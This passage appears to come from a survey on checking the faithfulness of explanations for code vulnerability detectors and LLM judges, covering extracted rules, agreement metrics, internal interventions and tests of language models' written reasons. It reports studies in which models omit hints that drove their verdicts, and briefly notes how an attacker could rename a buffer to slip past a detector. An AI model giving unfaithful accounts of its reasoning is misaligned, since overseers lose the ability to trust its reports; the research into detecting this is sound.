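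Scoring tokens one at a time can miss such a set. Suppose a detector scores a snippet 0.90 for "vulnerable" because it contains `strcpy` and `strcat`, either of which would be enough. Removing `strcpy` alone lowers the score to 0.88 and removing `strcat` alone lowers it to 0.87, so both calls look unimportant. Removing both lowers it to 0.20. In other code, two tokens matter only together, like the two sizes in a buffer overflow.

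Trying every combination of tokens takes too long, because a snippet of 50 tokens has 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and more than 10 billion sets of ten. A heuristic search tries only the promising sets, for instance by keeping the best few of each size and adding one token to each of them. It can miss the best set. In the example, it might drop both calls in the first round because neither has much effect alone.

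Zou and colleagues report in their abstract that their method achieved higher fidelity than existing explainers, especially when features depend on one another, which they say is common in practice. A search for combinations should help most in those cases. However, any method that chooses tokens by their effect on the score has an advantage in a test that measures the same effect. The comparison also covers only single predictions, and a set of tokens that matters in one snippet may not belong to a general rule.

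Zou and colleagues propose that experts use the rules to accept correct warnings and reject false alarms and missed flaws. An expert who reads "`strcpy` into a fixed-size buffer with no length check" and finds that pattern in the code has good reason to accept the warning. If the rule instead depends on a variable's name, the expert has reason to doubt the warning. In both cases the expert is judging whether the rule is plausible, which doesn't show that the detector used it.

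Das and colleagues mention a different search, by Suneja and colleagues, that reduces a program to the fewest tokens that preserve the detector's prediction. If those tokens no longer contain the flaw, the detector can make the same prediction without it.

For some simple models, one can calculate a sufficient set exactly. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) does this for a graph network whose class scores are weighted sums of its inputs. Most of the data consists of linked documents, where the inputs are the words in a document and its neighbours. Suppose there are two classes, and four words change the predicted class's lead by +5, +3, +1 and −2. The method considers each word in order and drops it if the lead would stay at or above zero no matter which of the dropped words were erased.

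- It drops the first word, because 3 + 1 − 2 leaves a lead of 2.
- It keeps the second, because 1 − 2 would leave −1.
- It drops the third, because 3 − 2 leaves 1.
- It drops the fourth, because the lead is at least 1 whether or not that word stays.

The second word is therefore sufficient by itself. The first word is also sufficient and has a larger effect, and the method dropped it only because it came first. Even an exact method can thus return only one of several correct sets. The calculation also depends on the weighted sum, so it doesn't apply to a transformer such as CodeBERT.

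### Fitting one rule to many predictions

To get a general rule, researchers usually describe each input by a few simple features and train a readable model on the black-box model's labels. Cavalcante and Rocha train shallow decision trees and turn each path through a tree into a rule. They report up to 30.2% higher agreement with the graph network and up to 83.8% fewer rules than an earlier method, LogicXGNN. The exact guarantee covers the set of words for one document but not the rules, because the trees are only fitted to the labels.

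An older experiment on text shows the steps in more detail. In *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018) explained a small network that sorts newsgroup posts into four topics: space, medicine, electronics and cryptography.

1. For each post, calculate the gradient of the predicted topic's output for every word, and multiply it by the word's value.
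2. Keep only the sign, so that each word becomes −1, 0 or 1.
3. Keep 1,000 of the 30,346 words, chosen by how informative they are.
4. Run a rule-learning algorithm on the network's labels. It adds conditions to a rule until the rule fits one part of the data, then prunes them on another part.

One resulting rule for electronics has nine conditions, and eight of them require a word, such as "key" or "medication", to be absent. The rule identifies electronics mostly by ruling out cryptography and medicine. Highlighting tokens could not show this, because only words that are present can be highlighted.

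In step 1, the sign of a word's gradient depends on which topic the network predicted. A post that contains "medication" may get 1 for that word if the network predicts medicine and −1 if it predicts space. The conditions therefore already contain information about the prediction, and nobody can check them without running the network. Cavalcante and Rocha's rules have the same problem, because a condition holds only if a word appears in the explanation of the predicted class. Such rules may match the model well without letting a reader predict its label from the text alone. For a detector, the conditions should refer to the code itself, such as whether a length check comes before a copy.

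### Rule agreement, precision and coverage

Let $f(x)$ be the detector's label for snippet $x$ and $R(x)$ the rule's label. Over $N$ snippets,

$$\text{rule agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[R(x_i) = f(x_i)]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. The true label doesn't appear in the formula. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) calculates precision, recall and F1 in the same way, with the model's predictions in place of the true labels.

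Suppose a detector flags 200 of 1,000 snippets. A rule flags 150, and the detector also flags 135 of those.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule agreement | Share of all snippets with the same label | 920/1,000 = 92% |
| Precision | Share of the rule's flags that the detector shares | 135/150 = 90% |
| Recall | Share of the detector's flags that the rule reproduces | 135/200 = 68% |
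| Coverage | Share of snippets that meet the rule's condition | 150/1,000 = 15% |

A rule that never flags anything would reach 80% agreement here, because the detector labels 800 snippets "safe". If the detector flagged one snippet in seventeen, the share of vulnerable functions in the Fan dataset, the same rule would reach 94%. Agreement therefore needs to be compared with the score from always predicting the most common label. Recall is also useful because it would be zero for this rule, which explains none of the detector's warnings.

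In the newsgroup experiment, average precision was 0.95 and average recall 0.69, which gave an F1 of 0.80. The rules were usually right when they applied, but they missed nearly a third of the posts that the network assigned to a topic. Sushil and colleagues tried 50 random seeds and many settings of the rule learner, and reported the best rule set. The F1 varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 10 to 18 percentage points, depending on the topic, so the same network can produce quite different rules.

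### Rules for judges of harmful text

More recent methods use ideas instead of single words. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) explains language models that label a text as harmful or harmless. Its method for general rules, GloVE, has five steps.

1. Ask a separate language model for reasons to call a text harmful and reasons to call it harmless.
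2. Use LIME to find the words that influenced the judge, and drop every reason that another model considers unsupported by those words.
3. Link the reasons for the judge's label with the reasons against it.
4. Group similar reasons over many texts, and replace each group with a general label that follows from as many of them as possible.
5. Turn the result into rules of the form "harmful if A, despite B".

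The same steps could work for a code detector, with "copies without checking the length" as a possible reason. But the check in step 2 is weak. Gajcin and colleagues write that they verify whether a reason is enough to flip the outcome, yet the procedure only tests whether the words LIME picks support that reason. It doesn't remove the reason from the text and run the judge again. LIME can also pick different words each time it runs.

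The table gives rule agreement on seven datasets for two judges. GELPE is an older method that fits a decision tree to important words.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE / GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE / GELPE |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 / 0.61 | 0.93 / 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 / 0.34 | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.57 / 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 / 0.56 | 0.70 / 0.61 |
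| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 / 0.22 | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.63 |

GloVE does at least as well as GELPE on every dataset for Granite Guardian, but the results for LlamaGuard are mixed. The highest values, on SimpleSafetyTests, are the least informative because that dataset consists of harmful requests, so the rule "everything is harmful" would agree almost perfectly with any competent judge. On XSTest with LlamaGuard, GELPE has slightly higher agreement than GloVE, but its F1 is 0.08, compared with 0.66 for GloVE, so its rules evidently reproduce hardly any of the judge's positive labels.

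Gajcin and colleagues also changed the texts and measured how the accuracy of the judge and the rules changed. When they pasted unrelated text around the OpenAIMod examples, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. They present this as a strength of the rules, which it is if the rules are meant to replace the judge. But an explanation of the judge should have predicted the fall.

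On the original dataset, the judge was 1 point more accurate than the rules. After the change, it would be about 32 points less accurate, so the two would disagree on at least about 32% of the texts and agree on at most about 68%, down from 83%. This estimate is rough because the altered texts came from a sample of 100.

### The same labels or the same features

Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) distinguish two kinds of fidelity in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*. External fidelity is how closely the rule's predictions match the model's, and rule agreement is one way to measure it. Internal fidelity is how closely the rule's way of deciding matches the model's. They point out that external fidelity doesn't guarantee internal fidelity.

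*Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) turns the distinction into three conditions. An ideal rule makes the same decisions as the model, bases them on the same features and ranks those features in the same order of importance. One can compare two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{c - d}{c + d}$$

where $c$ is the number of pairs of features that both rankings put in the same order and $d$ the number they put in opposite orders. Suppose a rule ranks the copying call first, then the buffer size, the length check and the variable name. The detector's ranking is the same except that the variable name comes first. The three pairs without the name are in the same order and the three pairs with it are reversed, so $\tau$ is 0, even if the rule and the detector give every test snippet the same label.

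For a neural detector, the ranking has to come from an explainer. If the explainer is wrong, $\tau$ can be low for a good rule or high for a bad one. Explainers disagree so much on VulDeePecker that the result would depend on which one the tester chose. Two models can also rank the features alike but use them differently. For example, one may flag code when a check is missing and the other when it is present.

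### Two rules that agree on 950 snippets

High agreement can be misleading. In an invented example, 1,000 snippets copy data into a buffer, and there are two candidate rules. The missing-check rule flags a snippet if no bound check comes before the copy. The shortcut flags it if the buffer is named `buf`. The shortcut would be an artefact, one of the stylistic patterns Pintore and colleagues warn about.

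The two rules give the same label on 950 snippets, and the detector gives that label too. On the other 50, the detector gives the shortcut rule's label 45 times.

| Snippets | Number | Missing-check rule matches the detector | Shortcut matches the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules give the same label | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| The rules give different labels | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 955 (95.5%) | 995 (99.5%) |

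The missing-check rule agrees with the detector on 95.5% of all snippets, but on only 10% of the snippets where the two rules differ. Someone who tested only this rule would probably publish it as a faithful explanation. The two rules give the same answer on the other 950 snippets, so those snippets are no evidence of which rule the detector follows. Adding more of them would only raise the overall agreement.

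A small random sample may contain no snippets on which the two rules disagree. With 20 snippets, the chance of this is about 36%, and both rules would then agree with the detector every time.

The shortcut's 99.5% agreement with the detector doesn't prove that the detector follows the shortcut either. A third rule might match the detector on all 1,000 snippets. The 50 snippets only show that the shortcut describes the detector much better than the missing-check rule does.

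### Building cases where the rules disagree

A tester can write such snippets instead of waiting to find them. Each snippet needs four versions, one for each combination of bound check (present or absent) and buffer name (`buf` or `dst`). The scores in the table are invented and assume a detector that reads names as written.

| Version | Missing-check rule | Shortcut | Detector's score for "vulnerable" |
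|---|---|---|---|
| No check, `buf` | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | 0.93 |
| No check, `dst` | Vulnerable | Safe | 0.38 |
| Check, `buf` | Safe | Vulnerable | 0.81 |
| Check, `dst` | Safe | Safe | 0.12 |

At a threshold of 0.5, all four labels match the shortcut. Changing the name from `buf` to `dst` lowers the score by 0.55 without a check and by 0.69 with one (0.62 on average). Adding a check lowers it by 0.12 for `buf` and 0.26 for `dst` (0.19 on average). The detector therefore responds to both, but much more to the name, so neither rule fully describes it.

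Adding a check also lengthens the snippet, so a snippet containing a check with a useless bound is a better comparison than one with no check. Testers should also look beyond their own ideas for rival rules. Variable names, code length, unreachable code and numbered placeholders have all affected detectors in earlier experiments, so they are good first candidates.

### Changing the condition and predicting new cases

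We can also test a rule without comparing it to another. If the detector follows the missing-check rule, adding a correct check to a flagged snippet should remove the warning, and deleting the check from a safe snippet should produce one.

Most methods return several rules, which complicates the first prediction. Suppose one rule flags a missing check and another flags any use of `gets`, which reads input without a limit. Adding a check to a snippet that also calls `gets` should leave the warning in place, because the second rule still applies. The tester therefore has to compare the detector's output on the edited code with what the whole rule set predicts. To test a rule that requires something to be absent, the tester adds it. For the electronics rule, this means inserting "key" into a post and checking whether the network still predicts electronics.

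Any rule can fit the examples used to write it, so the tester should set aside new snippets and write down the rule's predictions before running the detector on them. The new snippets should include the kinds of code people will rely on the rule for, such as code from other projects, longer functions and edited versions. Pasting text around the OpenAIMod examples was a change of this kind, and the rules failed to predict how the judge would respond.

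A rule that a program can apply may still be useless to a person. Gajcin et al. showed 18 colleagues either the GloVE or the GELPE rules and asked them to predict a judge's labels for ten XSTest prompts. Participants were right 60% of the time with GloVE and 58% with GELPE, and the difference was not significant. The study had no group without rules, so we can't tell whether either set of rules helped. If each group had nine members, each percentage comes from 90 answers and has a standard error of about 5 points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing between two labels.

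### Intervening inside the model

If a detector follows the missing-check rule, some part of its internal state should represent whether a check is present, and changing that part should change the verdict. Someone with access to the model can test this directly.

1. Write two versions of a snippet, one with a correct bound check and one with a useless bound. They should have the same number of tokens, so that their internal values line up.
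2. Run the detector on both and record the internal values at one layer.
3. Run it again on the version with the useless bound, but replace the values thought to represent the check with those from the correct version.
4. See how far the score moves towards the correct version's score.

One control replaces an equal number of randomly chosen values. Another swaps values between two snippets that both have a useless bound, which should leave the score about the same.

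Many studies do only the first half of this work, which is finding information in the model. They train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal values as input. *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) shows why this isn't enough. It tested three language models on functions from PrimeVul, given together with information about the surrounding project. A probe on the internal values classified 58.9% to 60.0% of the test functions correctly. The same models' direct yes-or-no answers to the same prompt were 7.4 to 8.7 percentage points less accurate, which is close to chance.

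The models' internal values therefore contain information about vulnerabilities that has little effect on their answers. Even if a probe can predict from these values whether a bound check is present, only an intervention can show that the verdict depends on the check.

REVA takes its verdict from the probe and ignores the model's answer. Lbath and Amini infer from its low rate of false positives and reversed pairs that the probe captures the vulnerability rather than surface features. The evidence for this is limited. With the best of the three models, the probe labelled both functions correctly in 22.3% of the test pairs, reversed the labels in 2.3%, and gave the vulnerable function and its repaired version the same label in the remaining 75.4%. A detector that followed a rule about the flaw would tell the two functions apart in far more pairs.

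### A rule about safe patterns

In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) use interventions to study how Gemma-2-2b, a language model with 2 billion parameters, classifies 472 functions from PrimeVul, half of them vulnerable. They conclude that the model relies mainly on "safety detectors", attention heads that recognise safe coding patterns, and classifies code as vulnerable when these heads stay inactive. This amounts to a readable rule that code is vulnerable unless it contains a familiar safe pattern.

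To support the rule, they disabled parts of the network. Replacing the values in layer 11 with their averages lowered the accuracy of vulnerability detection from 100% to 6%, and setting 20 selected neurons in layer 7 to zero reduced it by 50%. These parts clearly matter to the output. The starting value of 100% implies that the test used only functions that the model had classified correctly. On a balanced set, a model that always gave the same answer would still be right half the time, so a result of 6% suggests that the test set consisted mostly of vulnerable functions or that the damaged model no longer gave usable answers. In either case, the drop wouldn't show that layer 11 deals with vulnerabilities in particular. The planned interventions also don't include a random control, such as disabling 20 other neurons in the same layer.

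The way the study identifies safety detectors is open to another explanation. For each head, it compares correctly flagged functions (TP) with correctly cleared ones (TN):

$$I = (\bar m_{TP} - \bar m_{TN}) + 0.5\,(\bar H_{TN} - \bar H_{TP})$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average of the head's largest attention weight, and $\bar H$ is the average entropy, which is higher when the head spreads its attention over more tokens. The study counts a head with a negative score as a safety detector.

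Length alone can produce a negative score. Suppose a head gives every token equal attention and so does not distinguish between them. If cleared functions have 100 tokens and flagged ones 400, the largest weights are 0.01 and 0.0025 and the entropies are 4.61 and 5.99. The score is then −0.0075 + 0.5 × (−1.39) = −0.70, so this head would count as a safety detector.

The two groups seem to have differed in length. In PrimeVul's training set, Bian and colleagues found that long functions are vulnerable much more often than short ones. Al Atiiq and colleagues also report roughly 25,000 to 220,000 active values per layer for vulnerable functions, compared with 5,000 to 15,000 for the others. The model has only 2,304 such values per token, so the counts presumably add up over all tokens and grow with length.

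The comparison therefore can't distinguish "flags long functions" from "flags functions without a safe pattern". Matching the groups by length would separate the two. A direct test of the safety rule would add a familiar safe pattern, such as a bound check on an unrelated buffer, to a vulnerable function without repairing it. If the rule is right, the heads should become active and the verdict should change to "safe". Including the functions that the model got wrong would also help, because the true label and the verdict are always the same among correct predictions, which therefore can't show whether a head responds to the label or the verdict.

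### Why no test settles the matter

Many rules can match a detector's behaviour on the same test snippets. Suppose only five yes-or-no features of the code matter, such as whether it has a check and whether it calls `memcpy`. They can combine in 32 ways. If the test snippets include 24 of those combinations, 256 different rules match the detector on all of them and differ only on the eight missing combinations. Testing the detector on a snippet where two rules disagree can rule out one of them, but real code has so many more features that nobody can list all the rules that remain.

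A detector may also have no short set of if-then rules, even when its behavior is easy to describe in words. Suppose it flags code when at least 10 of 20 weak clues are present. If rules can only require clues to be present, an exact set would need 184,756 of them, one for each way of choosing 10 clues from 20. *NeuroRule* (2026) reports that rule sets trained directly on data struggle to match neural networks and that the best ones are often too complex to explain much. It instead fits rules to the network's outputs, with brevity as a second goal. Shorter rules are easier to read, but they may leave out the rare cases in which they would be wrong.

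People may not notice such gaps, because a rule that makes sense is easy to accept. In the GloVE study, participants rated the GloVE rules higher than GELPE's on every measure of satisfaction, and the difference in perceived usefulness was significant ($p$ = 0.04), although they were hardly better at predicting the judge. The study was small, and one significant result among several ratings is weak evidence. The risk may be greater for vulnerability detectors, because experts already know what a buffer overflow looks like. They would look for a missing check themselves, so a rule about one seems right to them, while a faithful rule about the name `buf` looks like the explainer's mistake.

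### When predicting the detector is enough

One reply is that nobody needs the detector's true rule, because what happens inside the network may not matter if a rule predicts the verdict well enough on the code people check. Bonasera and Carrizosa distinguish two uses of extracted rules, and the distinction supports part of this reply. Rules can explain a model's predictions or replace the model with a readable predictor. A replacement only has to give correct labels, so one should compare it with the true labels, and it need not resemble the original model.

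The reply also works for some explanations. If a team uses a detector on one project and the code changes slowly, a rule that predicts 95.5% of the detector's verdicts may be all the team needs to plan its reviews. Whoever reports the rule then has to state what range of code it covers, and someone has to keep checking that it still holds. REVA's accuracy was 6 points lower on PrimeVul's newer test functions than in cross-validation on older ones, which Lbath and Amini attribute to changes in code over time. A rule fitted to a detector's verdicts on old code may become less accurate at predicting its verdicts on new code for the same reason.

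The reply fails when people act on the rule, because their edits create cases where the rule is wrong. In the invented example, the missing-check rule predicts the detector well on code as programmers wrote it. A developer who gets a warning and believes the rule will add a bound check and keep the name `buf`. The rule now predicts "safe", but the detector still gives the code a score of 0.81. An attacker who wants to hide a flaw can leave the check out and rename the buffer `dst`, which lowers the score to 0.38. Both edits produce code on which the two rules disagree, so the 10% agreement on such snippets is a better guide than the 95.5% to how well the rule will predict the detector once people act on it.

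## Checking the written reasons of language models

A large language model can also act as the detector. It takes a function and returns a verdict with a written reason, such as "vulnerable, because nothing checks the index before the read". By May 2026, Mozilla had used a system built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 security bugs that it fixed in Firefox 150, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026). For memory errors, the system had to trigger AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports illegal memory access while a program runs. Such a report confirms the bug, but it doesn't show what led the model to it. Many verdicts come without that confirmation, so the reader has only the written reason.

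### A true reason and a faithful reason

A reason is factually correct if it describes the code accurately, which a reader can check by reading the code. It is faithful if the feature it mentions affected the model's verdict.

A function from the emulator QEMU reads `edid_blob[s->reg]` and then increases `s->reg`, without checking that the index stays inside the array. A model might flag the function and write that nothing checks `s->reg`. This reason is true, but it would be unfaithful if the model flagged the function because it associates QEMU with known flaws. Another model might flag the function because it wrongly assumes that the array has 16 entries. If it wrote that, its reason would be faithful even though it is false.

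A language model's written reason can be faithful or unfaithful whether it comes before or after the verdict. A reason written after the verdict can't have caused it, but it can still correctly report which part of the code the verdict depended on. A reason written before the verdict becomes part of the model's input, but the verdict may still depend on something else.

### Auditing the facts

Correct verdicts often come with false reasons. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, attribute 30.3% of language models' correct verdicts to hallucinated or causally wrong reasoning. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) puts the share at about 60%, but it also counts unverifiable claims, so the two figures aren't comparable. That paper also found flawed reasons as often with correct verdicts as with incorrect ones. If verdicts depended heavily on the flawed claims, we would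 expect flawed reasons to be more common with incorrect verdicts. The equal rates hint that many of the claims had little influence on the verdicts, although errors in side remarks would give the same result.

The result also depends on the method used to check the reasons. Many studies ask a second language model to judge them. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* proposes VERA, a tool that relies mostly on fixed syntactic checks against the source code and reportedly finds 87% of the errors that a free-form judge misses.

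*DREA* (2026) compares a model's reasons with the documented flaw instead of with the code. It calls a correct "vulnerable" verdict a lucky hit if the reason doesn't match the public record and the fix. A reason that describes a plausible but different vulnerability counts as wrong, so the reason given for a lucky hit may be true or even faithful.

### Accurate descriptions and the detector that received them

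An October 2026 study shows that auditing explanations for factual accuracy reveals little about what drives a verdict. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe each function from seven angles, including data flow, memory access and object lifetime. The model didn't receive the label, and its instructions prohibited words such as "vulnerable" and "safe". A separately trained detector then predicted the label from the code and the seven descriptions.

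Two reviewers audited 210 descriptions per language model, covering 30 functions, three from each of ten types of weakness. For each model, the table gives each reviewer's count and the main detector's F1 score with that model's descriptions.

| Model that wrote the descriptions | Fully correct, by reviewer | Detector's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 205 and 209 of 210 | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | 122 and 138 of 210 | 76.4% |

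The reviewers gave the same rating to 83.1% of the descriptions after reconsidering their disagreements. Cohen's kappa was 0.501, which is only moderate agreement on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. However, the gap between the two language models is far larger than the gap between the reviewers.

Trad and colleagues also measured what the GPT-5.4 descriptions contributed to detection on 526 test functions:

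| Version of the detector | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code and matching descriptions | 75.5% | 77.2% |
| Trained and tested on code alone | 67.9% | 69.9% |
| Trained with descriptions, tested without them | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| Trained with descriptions of other functions | 62.0% | 66.8% |

In the second row, which gives the fairest comparison, the descriptions add 7.3 points of F1. Removing the descriptions from a detector trained with them gives it unfamiliar input, as many removal operators do. The detector in the last row was trained on mismatched descriptions and tested on matching ones, so its input also changed between training and testing.

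The descriptions therefore helped the detector, but the audit can't show that any of them changed a verdict, because the reviewers compared the text with the code without running the detector. The descriptions also aren't reasons for a verdict, because a different model wrote them before there was one. The comparisons in the second table did involve running the detector, but they show only the average effect of all seven descriptions together. To test a single statement, such as "no visible check constrains `s->reg`", one would delete or reverse it and run the detector again.

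Replacing GPT-5.4's descriptions with DeepSeek's much less accurate ones lowered the detector's F1 by 0.8 points. With 526 functions, accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so a difference of this size could easily be chance. The detector evidently depended little on the details that reviewers marked as wrong. Accurate descriptions also didn't help GPT-5.4 reach its own verdicts. Its accuracy was 68.3% from the code alone and 65.4% when it also received the seven descriptions it had written.

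### Editing what the reason names

A faithfulness test changes the code and asks the model again.

1. Run the model on the original prompt several times in separate sessions, and count the "vulnerable" verdicts. Repeats are necessary because a language model can answer the same prompt differently.
2. List the features that the reason names.
3. Edit one named feature so that the reason no longer describes it correctly, keep the program valid, and run the model the same number of times.
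4. Do the same with features that the reason doesn't name, such as comments, variable names, file names and warnings from other tools.
5. Make a few neutral edits to see how much the count changes after any edit.

Every run has to start without the earlier reason in the prompt, or the model may simply follow its own text.

In an invented example, the QEMU function has the comment "FIXME: may read past the end". The model flags the function, and its written reason is that nothing checks `s->reg`.

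| Edit | Named in the reason | "Vulnerable" verdicts in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19 |
| Add a correct check on `s->reg` | Yes | 17 |
| Add a check with a useless bound | Control | 18 |
| Delete the comment | No | 5 |
| Rename a variable | No | 19 |

The model's stated reason is factually correct, since the original function has no check. But adding a correct check changes the count barely more than adding a useless one, while deleting the comment changes it by 14. The model relied mainly on the comment, which its reason doesn't mention.

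As with any repair, the verdict can stay the same because of other code. If the model's reason for the edited function mentions a second flaw, repairing both would show whether either one affects the verdict.

One can also ask the model to choose the edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models propose a change to the input and counts the change as faithful if it flips the model's own prediction. It also measures how close the edited text stays to the original. For code, this measure would be essential, since a model that rewrites the whole function can flip the verdict without identifying the code its original verdict depended on.

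*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) edits the explanation instead. The model classifies an input with its own explanation as supporting text, then rewrites the explanation to support another label and classifies the same input again. The original explanation counts as faithful if the label flips. This measures whether the model follows text in its prompt, so a model that is easily swayed by such text would pass even if its original explanation had nothing to do with its original answer.

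*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the results of such tests can't be reused for another model, or for a later stage of the same model's training, because they depend on how the tested model's decisions change under intervention.

### Omissions and false attributions

The reason in the example with the comment contains two errors, which *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, October 2026) defines precisely. The researchers gave language models questions together with outside information, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is X. Each model had to end its answer with a line naming the information it relied on, or "none". The researchers then removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times.

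- The suggestion is influential if the model answered X with it and gives X in at most one of the four reruns.
- It is non-influential if the model gives X in at least three reruns, or if it did not answer X in the first place.
- The remaining cases, with X in two reruns, don't count.

An omission is an influential suggestion that the final line doesn't name. A false attribution is a non-influential suggestion that the line does name. Balanced accuracy combines the two error rates:

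$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{omission rate} + \text{false-attribution rate})$$

A model that always writes "none" omits every influential suggestion and never makes a false attribution, which gives 0.50. Always naming the suggestion also gives 0.50, as does guessing.

Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. The table shows six of them.

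| Model | Influential cases | Omission rate | False-attribution rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 270 | 45% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 396 | 69% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 207 | 83% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 126 | 90% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 282 | 29% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 184 | 99% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models named an influential suggestion in at most 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also named suggestions in 65% of the cases where they made no difference. GPT-5 mini would have ranked first on a test that counted only omissions.

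A vulnerability detector often receives similar hints, such as a developer's suspicion or a warning from another tool. If the model flags the code only because of the hint and doesn't mention it, the developer will mistake the verdict for independent confirmation.

Hints are easier to test than code because removing a hint leaves the question intact, while removing a buffer's size changes the program and perhaps the correct verdict. Testing a yes-or-no verdict also takes more than four reruns. If a model flags a function half the time whatever the prompt contains, there is a 31% chance that it will flag the function at most once in four reruns, which would make a useless hint look influential. The chance that it will flag the function at most five times in 20 reruns is 2%.

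Zhou and colleagues also trained four open models to report whether a suggestion influenced their answer. Their method, CREDIT, keeps each model's reasoning and answer and rewrites only the final line to match the result of the removal test. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. The simple rule "name the suggestion whenever the answer matches it" scores 0.76–0.89, so part of this gain is less impressive than it looks. The rule works because models rarely give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. It can't separate influence from coincidence when the answer and the suggestion agree, so those cases are the better test. On them, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77.

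Training Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning gave a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50 in the final answer. So even if a detector's reasoning mentions an influence, the shorter reason shown to a developer may not.

The training also transferred unevenly. For information that CREDIT had not covered, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.51 to 0.75 on tags attached to the question, but only from 0.62 to 0.63 on notes in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. A version trained only on user suggestions fell from 0.72 to 0.53 at reporting the influence of tool outputs. So a detector trained to acknowledge a developer's suspicion might fail to mention a scanner's warning.

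### Closed models

Companies offer many of the strongest language models only through an interface that returns text. Their users can't compute gradients, read attention weights or replace internal values, and they often can't get the probability of a verdict either. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, June 2026) excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families from its experiments because neither exposes any probabilities.

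Editing the prompt and counting verdicts still works, but it is imprecise and slow. With 20 runs, the share of "vulnerable" verdicts has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so a fall from 90% to 80% could be chance. Testing ten edits of one function at 20 runs each takes 220 runs, including 20 for the original.

A tempting shortcut is to explain an open model that gives the same answers and assume that the closed model has the same reasons. Chlenski and colleagues tested this assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. For a question with the answer "true" or "false", they computed the log-odds and the change when segment $i$ of the prompt is missing:

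$$\ell(x) = \ln P(\text{true}\mid x) - \ln P(\text{false}\mid x), \qquad \Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \setminus i)$$

The change $\Delta\ell_i$ is the segment's attribution. They compared models by $r^2$, the square of the Pearson correlation. On 3,270 questions from BoolQ, the median $r^2$ over pairs of models was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the attributions when the segments were whole sentences, and 0.719 and 0.168 when they were single words. For code, the word-level result is more worrying, because a single number or operator can determine whether a copy is safe.

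They also changed the system prompt. On 400 text pairs from ANLI, which sets the same task as e-SNLI, the mean $r^2$ between the models' predictions was 0.385 under the original prompt and rose to 0.480 under ten alternative prompts. But the new prompts did not affect the models in the same way. When the researchers used the shift that each prompt caused in a model's log-odds as the attribution, the mean $r^2$ between models was only 0.092. With the best optimised prompts it fell to 0.044, although the predictions still agreed at 0.478.

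The fall from 0.092 to 0.044 compares two sets of new prompts. Neither set has an earlier value for comparison, because the shifts are measured from the original prompt. These attributions also describe the effect of instructions rather than of missing input. In the closest comparison on the same dataset, removing parts of the prompt gave a median of 0.145, which is also low.

The contrast between answers and attributions on BoolQ is weaker than it appears from the medians. Two models that usually answer correctly both give high log-odds to true statements and low log-odds to false ones, which raises the correlation between their predictions. When the correct answer was "true", $r^2$ was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions; when it was "false", the values were 0.407 and 0.429. So the models may agree on reasons about as well as they agree on finer differences in confidence. An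 $r^2$ of about 0.43 is still too low to justify presenting one model's explanation as another's.

Similar attention patterns don't make it safer to estimate one model's attributions from another's attention. Average attention was similar across open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904 between them, but one model's attention predicted another's attributions with an $r^2$ of only 0.002.

An open model can still help identify which text influenced another model's answer. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where a single sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing by word overlap and 29% for chance. In the other prompts, it was right 47% of the time. A verdict that depends on one call to `gets` resembles the first group of prompts, while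 an overflow verdict that depends on two sizes on different lines probably resembles the second.

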